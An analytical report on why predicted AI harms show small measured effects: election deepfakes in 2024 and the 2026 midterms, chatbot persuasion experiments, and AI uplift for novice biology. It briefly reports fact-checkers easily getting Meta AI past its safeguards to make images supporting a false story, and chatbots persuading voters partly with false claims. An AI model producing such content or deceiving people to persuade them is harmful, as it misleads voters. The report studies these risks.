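# Why dramatic predicted AI harms repeatedly show small measured effects

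## What was predicted, and four ways to explain a small effect

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, which runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous quantities of text to continue almost any text sensibly. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months researchers, company heads and officials were describing how people might misuse such tools. They repeatedly raised three fears: that deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video of something that did not happen) would decide elections, that chatbots would persuade voters in large numbers, and that AI would help novices, people with little or no laboratory training, make progress towards biological weapons.

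When researchers later looked for these harms, they mostly found small effects, or none that their studies could detect, even as some other harms from AI grew large. A small effect can mean that the danger was never there, that something else is holding the harm back, that nobody has measured the harm properly, or that it has not arrived yet.

### What people said would happen

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, ideally by a given date, and events can prove it wrong. It is easy but unfair to count a warning as a failed forecast, because a warning is only a claim that something could happen, and a year in which it doesn't happen does not refute that.

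On elections, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron warned in *Deep Fakes* (2019) that the potential to sway an outcome "is real", especially if the attacker releases a fake too late for the victim to debunk it. They also forecast that well-executed and well-timed fakes "are bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". No election can refute that forecast, because it has no deadline. Their main example is from 2017, when Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in France, altered some and dumped them all online. By Chesney and Citron's account, the operation fizzled because investigators could easily trace it, Macron's team had planted decoy documents, the material was dull, and the dump came early enough for rebuttal. A deepfake would have solved only the problem of dull material.

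As 2024 approached, some predictions came with dates. "I expect a tsunami of misinformation," the AI researcher Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press, in a story that Fortune (2023) carried that December. He added that he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong. This was a real forecast, but only of the volume of misinformation, so it could come true even if nobody believed the fakes. Two weeks later, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top risk for the next two years, based on a September 2023 survey of more than 1,400 experts and leaders. A companion article, the World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), described distorted information, amplified by AI, that "could destabilize societies". The ranking ordered worries by size and did not estimate what AI would do to any vote,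 though people have cited it as a prediction ever since.

Some experts disagreed at the time. In April 2023 Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Fortune (2023) that he did not think AI would "completely change the game" in 2024, because recent elections had already been full of misinformation written by humans. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had also predicted that there would be no misinformation apocalypse. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists earlier alarms about misinformation over OpenAI's GPT-2 model in 2019, before the 2020 US election, and over Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. It also cites a 1912 bill in the US Congress against retouching photographs without the subject's consent.

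The 2024 election passed without what Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, called the "anticipated avalanche". The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) then said the 2026 midterms were "set to be the first election cycle" in which deepfakes mattered significantly. In October 2026, The Fulcrum's *How Deepfakes and AI Misinformation Are Reshaping Election Risks* (2026) said 2024 "was supposed to be" the first AI election, and also relayed a new warning about the midterms.

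Predictions about persuasion have a similar mix of "could" and "will". On 16 May 2023 Senator Josh Hawley asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether people concerned about elections should worry about language models. Altman said yes, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. With an election due the next year, the models' ability to manipulate and persuade, through what he called "interactive disinformation", was among his greatest concerns. He also thought people would adapt, as they had to Photoshop. This was a warning, but he made a forecast on 25 October 2023, in a post that the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. He expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. He gave no date, and his forecast was about an ability, so a chatbot that outargued every human in a laboratory would fulfil it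 even if it changed no votes.

Political scientist Archon Fung and legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supplied the mechanism in June 2023, in Scientific American's *How AI Could Take Over Elections*. They imagine a machine called Clogger that writes messages for each voter, learns by trial and error which ones change votes, and keeps up a running conversation with millions of people at once. If one party used it, the other would have to follow. The whole scenario is hypothetical. In their mock disclaimer for Clogger's messages, a single message raises the recipient's chance of voting for the candidate by 0.0002%. The figure is a joke, but the scenario does depend more on the number of messages than on the force of any one of them.

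The biological prediction is the most carefully worded. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave it to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. His company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could supply the steps towards a biological attack that neither Google nor textbooks explain. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) reported that they could supply some, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" if nobody put appropriate guardrails in place. The spoken version quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* omits the condition about guardrails. Without that condition, a harmless 2026 would count against the prediction, even though guardrails might have prevented the harm. In both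 versions, he was predicting what AI would be able to do and who could then attempt an attack, not that an attack would happen.

### How studies state the size of an effect

Hardly any of these statements attached a number to the harm. Studies have to, and they do it in a handful of standard ways.

Any effect of AI is a difference from the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, so the best substitute is a randomized trial. Researchers randomly assign people either to a treatment, such as a conversation with a chatbot, or to a comparison group. Random assignment evens out the groups, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the treatment. In trials of dangerous skills, the comparison group can normally still search the web, and researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI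 than with the tools they already had.

The simplest unit for a change in opinion is the percentage point. If support for a policy goes from 40% to 41%, it has risen by one percentage point. Many studies instead ask people to rate their agreement on a scale. Because scales differ, researchers convert the shift into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within the group. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have an SD of 25, a message that moves the average by 5 has an effect of 0.2 SD, which can be compared with an effect measured on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither unit is enough to judge whether an effect matters, because a gain of one percentage point is a weak result for an advertisement but would decide a tied election.

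For tasks that people either complete or fail, researchers often report a risk ratio, which is the success rate in the AI group divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. One of the few numerical forecasts in this field was made before a laboratory trial with 153 novices. Subject experts and practised forecasters predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% with the internet alone, a ratio of 2.25. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a ratio of 0.79 for the trial.

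This result does not settle whether the forecasters were wrong, because the confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval contains 1, so this is a null result, meaning that the study found no statistically detectable effect. But the interval also contains 2.25, so the data are compatible with an effect that large. A null result does not show that the effect is zero, and how much it rules out depends on statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

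### Two models of the causal chain

A model's ability leads to harm in the world only through a causal chain, a sequence of steps that must all succeed. Tuquero reports that, in the 2024 assessment of US intelligence officials, a foreign actor would have to get past the restrictions on AI tools, avoid detection, and then target and spread the material to threaten an election with AI content. For persuasion, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an older two-step chain from political science, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. For biological weapons, the chain runs through design, production and release. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), current AI mainly makes certain steps of a known pathway easier.

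How much an attacker gains from improving one step depends on how the steps combine. Two simple models cover most cases.

In the product model, each step succeeds with some probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded, and the chance of harm is all of these multiplied together:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models a cyberattack as a series of steps that must all succeed, a structure it calls an AND-gate. The chance of harm is the product of the steps' probabilities. If AI raises one step's probability from p to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, it multiplies the chance of harm by 1/p, the most that improving that step can achieve. If people already manage the step 80% of the time, AI can raise the chance of harm by a factor of at most 1.25. If they manage it half the time, the limit is 2, and if they manage it one time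 in fifty, the limit is 50. The bound is therefore reassuring only where AI helps with steps people could mostly do anyway.

The same bound applies when a step can be completed by more than one route, which Anterola and colleagues call an OR-gate. Their example is an intruder who can get into a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If the two routes succeed independently with probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI by editing, miscaptioning or reusing old footage, are one such route, and deepfakes add a second. If cheap fakes already succeed with probability p, adding deepfakes can multiply the chance of success by at most 1/p.

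The gain may fall short of 1/p if people who pass an early step only with AI's help are less skilled than those who would have passed it alone, and so fail more often at later steps. AI may also improve several steps at once, and small improvements multiply. Raising the success rate of each of five steps from 0.5 to 0.6 makes overall success about two and a half times as likely.

In the weakest-step model, the weakest step, or bottleneck, sets the outcome, and improving any other step does nothing. Economists study chains of both kinds under the names "O-ring" and "weak-link". *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that "O-ring" refers to the gasket whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Better engines would not have saved the shuttle. The weakest-step model suits situations where something flows through stages of limited capacity. For example,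 a propagandist who can get only 200 fakes a day in front of people gains nothing from software that makes a million. Kapoor and Narayanan make essentially this argument about misinformation. They argue that AI has cut the cost of producing it, but that the bottleneck is distribution.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the models can differ. Suppose a campaign to swing an election with a deepfake has four steps: making a convincing fake (0.8), showing it to enough undecided voters (0.1), getting them to believe it (0.2), and changing enough votes to alter the result (0.05). In the weakest-step column, the numbers are better read as levels of performance than as probabilities.

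| Change (all numbers invented) | Product model | Weakest-step model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0008 | 0.05 |
| Perfect the fake: 0.8 to 1 | 0.0010 (×1.25) | 0.05 (no change) |
| Double the reach: 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.0016 (×2) | 0.05 (no change) |
| Double the effect on votes: 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.0016 (×2) | 0.10 (×2) |

Making the fake perfect, the step that most alarmed people, has little effect in one model and none in the other. The bottleneck also shifts in the last row of the weakest-step column. Once the effect on votes reaches 0.1, reach is equally weak, so raising the effect on votes further does nothing unless reach improves too.

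Both models describe a single attempt, but harm also depends on how many attempts there are. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that each succeeds, and h is the damage when one does. The 1/p bound limits only P. If AI reduces the effort per attempt enough that people make ten times as many, expected harm can rise tenfold even if nobody's chance of success changes. This is a real possibility in cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the risk into number of actors, number of attempts, probability of success and damage per attack. Its tentative estimates show AI raising total risk in seven of nine scenarios, with no single factor dominating. A trial that measures how well one novice performs will miss an effect on the number of attempts.

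### Four explanations and what each one predicts

The first possibility is that the effect is small because of a real limit that better AI can't overcome. Persuasion could have such a limit if listeners can only be moved so far. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation works mainly on people who already agree with it, and that convincing anyone else is very hard with or without AI. If the limit is real, repeating the same experiment with a model two generations newer should show the same small effect.

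A bottleneck elsewhere in the chain also keeps the measured effect flat for a while. If the bottleneck is distribution, the effect should change when distribution changes, even if the model stays the same. Chen and colleagues point to a bottleneck of this kind. Most persuasion experiments rely on forced exposure, meaning that researchers pay or tell people to take in the message, whereas a real campaign has to win their attention first. That step would become much easier if voters started bringing their political questions to chatbots of their own accord.

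This explanation also covers safeguards, because each one is a step that an attacker has to get past. The political scientist Daniel Schiff told Tuquero that bans, detection and public awareness all mattered in 2024, and Amodei's condition about guardrails follows the same logic. This version of the explanation predicts more harm wherever somebody removes a safeguard. It is hard to test, because measured harm would be small whether the safeguards worked or were never needed.

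Another possible explanation is weak measurement. The harm may already be sizeable, but the studies are too small, too short or aimed at the wrong outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the low number of election deepfakes on record might partly reflect gaps in the database they used. If this explanation is right, better studies of the same AI should find larger effects. Researchers have to settle what counts as better beforehand, since anyone who dislikes a null result can call the study weak. Better studies can also find smaller effects. For example, Chen and colleagues expect that ignoring the cost of winning attention exaggerates the threat from chatbots.

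The last explanation is that AI systems are not yet capable enough to cause the predicted harms. In 2023, Meserole thought video deepfakes were not yet good enough to play a big role, but said this might change by 2028. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their mid-2025 result as a worst case for later systems. If this explanation is right, effects should grow with each model generation when the study design and the rest of the chain leading to harm stay the same.

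Suppose a trial finds that a chatbot shifts support for a policy by 2 percentage points, and researchers repeat it unchanged with the next two generations of model. If the effect has reached a limit, they would find 2 points both times, whereas if it is at an early stage, they might find about 4 and then 7. If the problem is weak measurement, a larger and better-designed trial of the original chatbot might find 5 points instead of 2. None of these experiments would reveal a bottleneck, because the researchers have paid people to sit through the conversation. With a bottleneck, the effect would be 2 points in the laboratory and close to zero in the electorate, until something changed how voters come across chatbots.

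The explanations can also overlap. If AI removes its own bottlenecks, the bottleneck and early-stage explanations predict much the same curve of effects over time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that gains from automation depend on how tasks are arranged in a workflow as well as on how many of them AI can do, and predicts that the gains will grow as AI becomes reliable enough to carry out longer runs of steps. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews economic growth models in which whatever is hardest to improve holds growth down even after AI takes over much of production and research, and one in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes the bottlenecks.

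Real evidence is also messier than the invented trial because several things change at once. A later study will typically use a newer model, may well have a larger sample, and will recruit people with more practice at using chatbots. If it finds a bigger effect, an early stage, weak measurement or a bottleneck in users' skill could each explain why the earlier effect was smaller. To separate these explanations, a study would also need to test the old model with the new participants, or the new model under the old design.

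## Deepfakes in elections from 2024 to the 2026 midterms

The 2024 US election was the first held with AI image, audio and video generators in wide public use. Several groups listed the fakes that appeared in it and in other countries' elections that year. Those lists are most of the evidence that the feared wave of deepfakes never came, so the strength of that evidence depends on how the groups compiled them.

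### What the 2024 counts found

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world and judged whether the person behind each one meant to deceive. They saw no such intent in half of them, 39 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela put AI avatars on screen to avoid government retribution. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they were apparently just trying to improve their material. Four of the other 39 cases, the deceptive ones, were financial scams that used fake politicians as bait, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

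Thirty-five is a small number for a year of elections worldwide. The German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, kept a separate list with 133 entries, though it began collecting in September 2023. The two lists roughly agree, but both presumably relied on press coverage and would have missed the same things. The coding is also uncertain. Intent is a judgement call, and one video that WIRED had listed as AI turned out to feature a hired stage actor.

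The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted only AI-made items that had gone viral around the 2024 UK, French and European Parliament elections, and found 27. According to VICE, the institute saw almost no evidence that AI had affected the elections. Counting viral items makes sense when looking for a fake that could swing a national vote, because such a fake would need a large audience, but it is likely to miss fakes sent to a few thousand voters in one town or passed around in private messages.

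Neither approach shows how AI compares with other ways of misleading people. The News Literacy Project, a US education non-profit, catalogued known falsehoods about the 2024 US election, whatever their method, and AI accounted for 6% of them. Kapoor and Narayanan report that cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI content in the project's records. That would make cheap fakes around 40% of the falsehoods, with roughly half using other methods, such as plain text claims. The catalogue contains only falsehoods that somebody had spotted, and its compilers could easily have mistaken a very good deepfake for real footage.

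Meta's figure was even lower. Tuquero quotes Nick Clegg, then the company's president for global affairs, as saying that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation. That total seems to include misinformation on every subject, so AI's share of political misinformation could have been higher. Meta also had an interest in reporting a low number.

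These counts don't measure how many people believed a fake, and they give a fake seen by a hundred people the same weight as one seen by ten million. They also miss undetected fakes, which are presumably the most convincing. But a fake has to reach a great many people to sway a national election, and the more people see it, the more likely a reporter or the victim's campaign is to expose it. The counts are therefore decent evidence that no hidden deepfake decided a national election in 2024, but weak evidence about local races and private chats.

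There is also a little evidence about audiences. Herbert Chang, a social scientist at Dartmouth College, co-wrote a study that found AI-generated images spread less than traditional memes. He told Tuquero that accounts with large followings on platforms like Instagram used AI less. A Purdue University team that keeps a database of political deepfakes found that most were satire, followed by attempts to damage somebody's reputation and then entertainment. Satire can still hurt a candidate, but not by making people believe that the events it shows happened.

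### Why the fakes may have added little

Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is partly that similar fakes were already cheap to make without AI. They estimated that a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor could have produced something similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases for a few hundred dollars at most. People also kept using the old methods. In India, someone cut the word "not" out of a clip of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for Narendra Modi. In the US, someone slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In another video, an actor falsely claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. Analysts traced that video to a Russian network they call Storm-1516. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to 1.

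A few hundred dollars is a small expense for a campaign or a foreign government that wants one video, but it adds up for somebody who wants ten thousand. The man who cloned President Joe Biden's voice for a robocall in January 2024 said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1. If that is typical, AI has cut the price of some fakes by a factor of several hundred, which could greatly increase the number of attempts without making each one more effective. There is little sign of such an increase in the counts through the end of 2024. Either the extra fakes went unseen, or price had not been limiting the number of attempts.

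Kapoor and Narayanan think the price of making fakes hardly mattered, because they see distribution as the limiting factor. Donald Trump shared pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, and many news outlets blamed AI. Two of the pictures were real photographs of a Trump supporter who likes Swift. Anyone could have made the rest by editing photos or giving people free T-shirts to pose in, and the pictures spread because Trump posted them. Trump also didn't need a deepfake to spread the claim that migrants were being brought into the country to vote, which he repeated in speeches and interviews. By October 2024, more than half of Americans told pollsters they were concerned about noncitizens voting, though the poll cannot show how much of that concern came from Trump.

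The other half of their argument is about demand. If misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, they have little reason to inspect it closely, which explains why video-game footage and pictures from unrelated events work as propaganda. It also implies that extra fakes are mostly seen by the same partisans, who were already consuming plenty of misinformation. The story about immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, fits the pattern. Trump and his running mate JD Vance made the false claim first, and AI images of it spread widely online when it was already popular.

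This account fits a US presidential race well, but it is easy to apply too broadly. Kapoor and Narayanan say it may apply best in polarized countries with close races, where the leading parties reach voters about equally well and people who want misinformation can already get as much as they like. It fits less well in a party primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party and loyalty gives voters much less reason to accept or dismiss a fake about one of them. It also fits less well in a local race that no newspaper covers, because few people are competing to supply voters with information of any kind.

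The argument also considers only whether fakes change minds, but they can matter in other ways. Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers behind the Purdue database, told Tuquero that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan animus. A fake showing Harris as a communist may make a voter who already dislikes her angrier. It may also lead that voter to donate, or to vote instead of staying home, and none of the 2024 counts could detect these effects.

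Safeguards may also explain why deepfakes had little measured effect. Sixteen US states had passed laws on AI in elections, many requiring labels on synthetic media close to a vote. OpenAI banned campaigns from using its services, and OpenAI's and Meta's tools refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. The number of refusals shows that many people wanted such images, but not how many meant to deceive anyone. The safeguards also failed at times. PolitiFact, the fact-checking site that Tuquero writes for, easily got Meta AI to produce images that could have supported the pet-eating story.

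Safeguards and cheap fakes do not fit together well as explanations. If an actor or an editor can replace AI for a few hundred dollars, blocking AI should hardly reduce misinformation, because people will hire one instead. The foreign operations that US intelligence agencies flagged in 2024 relied more often on actors in staged videos than on AI. Safeguards may have pushed the operations towards actors, or the operations may have been using methods they already knew. Either way, the safeguards would not have reduced the total harm by much.

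### The Biden robocall, and real footage dismissed as fake

The most famous deepfake of 2024 provides little evidence about how deepfakes affect elections. Shortly before New Hampshire's primary, voters there received a phone call in which Biden's cloned voice asked them not to vote. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone networks, banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. The consultant faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, but a jury acquitted him of the charges in 2025.

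People who worry about deepfakes see the robocall that faked the president's voice as proof that one person with a dollar can attempt large-scale voter suppression. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the call was a fixed recording, which a voice impersonator could have made about as easily, and that it could only work on people who believed the president was phoning them personally to ask them not to vote. They are right about this call, but their argument would be weaker for an AI caller that could answer questions, because replacing it would take many impersonators. It is unclear whether the call kept anyone from voting. Nobody repeated the stunt during the campaign, which could mean that the penalties deterred people or that nobody thought it had worked.

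Deepfakes can cause harm even when nobody uses one, because once the public knows fakes exist, a dishonest person can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Chesney and Citron, whose 2019 paper supplied some of the early warnings, named this benefit the "liar's dividend". Trump tried to use it at least twice before the 2024 vote. He claimed that AI had generated a montage of his gaffes released by the Lincoln Project, an anti-Trump group, and a crowd at a Harris rally in Michigan. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a porn forum. An expert told a local television station that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible".

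Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the liar's dividend is a real danger but set it aside as a different problem from misinformation. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but their headline conclusion therefore does not cover one of the main ways AI could damage an election. Counting deepfakes more carefully would not help, because these cases involve no deepfake to count.

Still, politicians disowned embarrassing material long before AI, so a list of false denials is not evidence that AI has caused harm. The Washington Post called Robinson's story the 2024 version of the "I was hacked" defense in a headline Tuquero cites. The AI excuse would add harm if it persuaded more people than "I was hacked" would have. An experiment could test this by giving people the same scandal with different excuses.

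A vaguer worry is that voters will stop trusting anything. A December story carried by Michigan Public (2024) quotes the view that there was a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" and that people had started to give up. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily, who co-directs the Stanford Law AI Initiative, says that the more artificial media people consume, the less able they will be to tell true from false, and the less they may care. This could be the most serious harm, but it is also the hardest to measure, because Americans had already been losing faith in politicians and institutions for years. Persily says only that AI exacerbates the trend.

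### Indonesia, India and Romania

Some of the most striking uses of AI in elections outside the US did not deceive voters. In Indonesia, the political party Golkar used AI to make a video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Soon afterwards Suharto's son-in-law Prabowo Subianto, whom Golkar also backed, won the presidency. Prabowo is a former general accused of many human rights abuses, and his campaign used AI-made cartoon avatars to make him look likable. Kapoor and Narayanan regard this as ordinary propaganda that would have cost very little without AI. They may be right, but sorting cases by whether they deceive is a poor way to tell whether this kind of propaganda works. The Suharto video might have won votes even though everyone who watched it knew he was dead.

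Kapoor and Narayanan report that people in India used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information, and that one fact-checker there reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes.

Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024 after videos promoting him spread rapidly on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, and its ruling mentioned the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence. But the intelligence documents that the president had declassified two days earlier dealt mostly with coordinated accounts and paid influencers, which are ways of getting videos in front of people. If the operation did win Georgescu his votes, it did so mainly through distribution, which supports the critics' view that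 distribution is the main difficulty.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns took up AI video on a large scale two years later. The best record comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. Its first count found at least $19.7 million spent on 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by late May (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). The total rose to just under $80 million on 164 ads by early September (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026) and $137 million on 220 ads in October (Wesleyan Media Project, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a final figure from the journalism institute Poynter and described it as more than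 3,000 times the 2024 amount.

The growth is real, but the multiple is close to meaningless because Wesleyan had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024, and even modest spending now would be a large multiple of that. The group also called its May count "a new line of analysis", so it may have searched the 2024 ads less thoroughly. Total political advertising is a better comparison. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put that total at more than $7 billion for the cycle by late October, so the AI ads that have been identified account for less than 3% of the money.

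The true share is certainly higher. Wesleyan's researchers followed news reports about AI ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watched for AI visuals in their own tracking. They then used spending estimates from the ad-tracking company AdImpact. They say this undercounts AI ads, since it is often impossible to tell whether an ad-maker used AI. They would also miss most behind-the-scenes use of AI. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a survey of political consultants in which 83% used AI tools for work at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier. Much of that work is drafting scripts, analysing data and writing fundraising emails.

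The $187 million doesn't measure deception either. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, explains that the ads in Wesleyan's October count ranged from ones that used AI in place of stock footage of a handshake to ones that faked a candidate's likeness. Wesleyan's published totals combine them all. A breakdown like the one Kapoor and Narayanan made for 2024 would be far more useful than another total.

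Only 27% of the 220 ads carried a disclaimer. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers, which turns up labelled ads far more easily than unlabelled ones. Leaving the label off is often legal. Federal law does not require one, and Greenwood counts 30 states that require some kind of disclaimer. The project's co-directors, Michael Franz and Travis Ridout, blamed this patchwork of state laws in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026).

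The best-known target was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Rogelberg describes an ad by his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, in which an AI double of Talarico scribbles in a Bible with a crayon and gives an invented speech about God and gender. "They are lying about a candidate in this race," Talarico said. Axios described a realistic Paxton ad in which the fake Talarico delivers some of his most controversial material, so viewers may not always have been able to tell invention from quotation. Another group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six AI ads about him within days. According to PolitiFact, one shows him as a dishevelled preacher standing in the street with a sign reading "God is nonbinary".

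These ads challenge the argument that cheap fakes were already good enough. In 2024, a few hundred dollars could buy a misleading edit or a voice impression, but not a lifelike video of a particular politician in a scene that never took place, at a quality that a Senate campaign would put its name to. The distribution argument fits the 2026 evidence fairly well. Showing the 220 ads in the October count to voters cost an average of more than $600,000 per ad, and AI did not reduce that cost. But by 2026 the technology was being used by campaigns and political groups that already had the money to buy an audience, which an anonymous forger in 2024 usually did not.

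### Did the ads work?

Talarico's win doesn't show that the ads failed, because nobody knows how many votes he would have received without them. He could have lost tens of thousands of votes because of the Bible ad and still won, or gained some from people it disgusted.

The same caution applies to claims that a fake worked. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, lost his primary after an AI-generated ad attacked him. In an interview after the loss, quoted in The Fulcrum, he said the ad was "actually very effective on the boomers". A primary is the kind of contest in which a fake might matter, for the reasons given earlier, but Massie was not in a position to measure the ad's effect, and a defeated candidate has an incentive to blame a fake. He also recalled that his daughter, who lives outside his district, overheard a voter in the next booth looking for his opponent's name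 on a ballot that didn't contain it. That story shows how little some voters know, which would be true in many elections without AI.

Professional opinion is not much better as evidence. The Express Tribune (2026) reported in May that political strategists and experts thought the ads appeared effective, but strategists who make or sell such ads are likely to think so. Comparing campaigns that used AI with campaigns that did not would mostly compare Republicans with Democrats, because Republican advertisers ran 81% of the ads in Wesleyan's October count and accounted for 88% of the spending. Voters had many other reasons to prefer one party or the other that year.

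Experiments avoid this problem, and a few exist. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which deepfakes influenced opinion as effectively as real media and scored as high or higher for credibility. This is good evidence that deepfakes are convincing enough to sway opinion. It doesn't show whether they sway opinion more than a cheap fake or a narrator reading the same accusation, which is the comparison that matters for the cheap-fake argument.

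Labels seem to weaken the effect. The foundation attached to the American Association of Political Consultants put AI disclaimers on a mixture of real and fake videos and showed them to voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that a disclaimer made voters pay closer attention and trust the content significantly less, and concludes that AI ads might backfire. This can only apply where people see a label, and nearly three-quarters of the ads that Wesleyan found did not have one. If the disclaimers reduced trust in the real videos as well as the fake ones, a campaign could use the same suspicion to discredit genuine footage.

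Backlash against the sponsor is possible too. In a survey by the same foundation, reported by Greenwood, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something he never said, and 84% said the same even of a campaign cloning its own candidate's voice. Voters also say they dislike negative advertising, yet campaigns keep paying for it. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes research that hints at a real penalty, in which consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. But an ad may persuade people who dislike it. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters who recognize an ad as AI may still absorb the misinformation in it.

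Without the deepfake, Paxton's campaign would have run a conventional attack on Talarico, probably about the same subjects, so any of these effects has to be compared with the effect of that ad. An experiment could measure the difference by randomly showing some voters the deepfake, others a conventional ad making the same accusations, and the rest no political ad. Comparing the deepfake with real footage, as the Utah researchers did, cannot fully answer the question for an ad like Paxton's, because there is no real footage of Talarico giving that speech.

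## How far chatbots move opinion, in experiments and in ordinary use

In experiments, a single conversation with a chatbot can raise support for a policy by 10 to 20 percentage points. But these experiments require participants to have the conversation, and researchers usually measure their opinions minutes later. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot slip arguments into people's everyday use of it. After eight weeks, support had moved by about 1 point.

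### When people have to listen

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) that chatbots could shift opinions about presidential candidates, even though most voters already know what they think of both. In experiments around the US presidential election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, a chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates over three to five rounds of messages. People in all three countries moved towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Lin and colleagues report a bigger shift in candidate preference than video ads typically produce, and about a third of it remained more than a month later.

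Experiments generally find that ads move opinion very little, though, so an effect can be much larger than an ad's and still be modest. The effect may also not carry over to real politics, and participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That knowledge could have made them more guarded, which would make the result more impressive, but they had also agreed to sit through the argument, which most voters have not.

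The chatbots persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, some of them false, according to Science Media Centre España's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a companion study in Britain, found the same and also tested how a model's size and training affect its persuasiveness.

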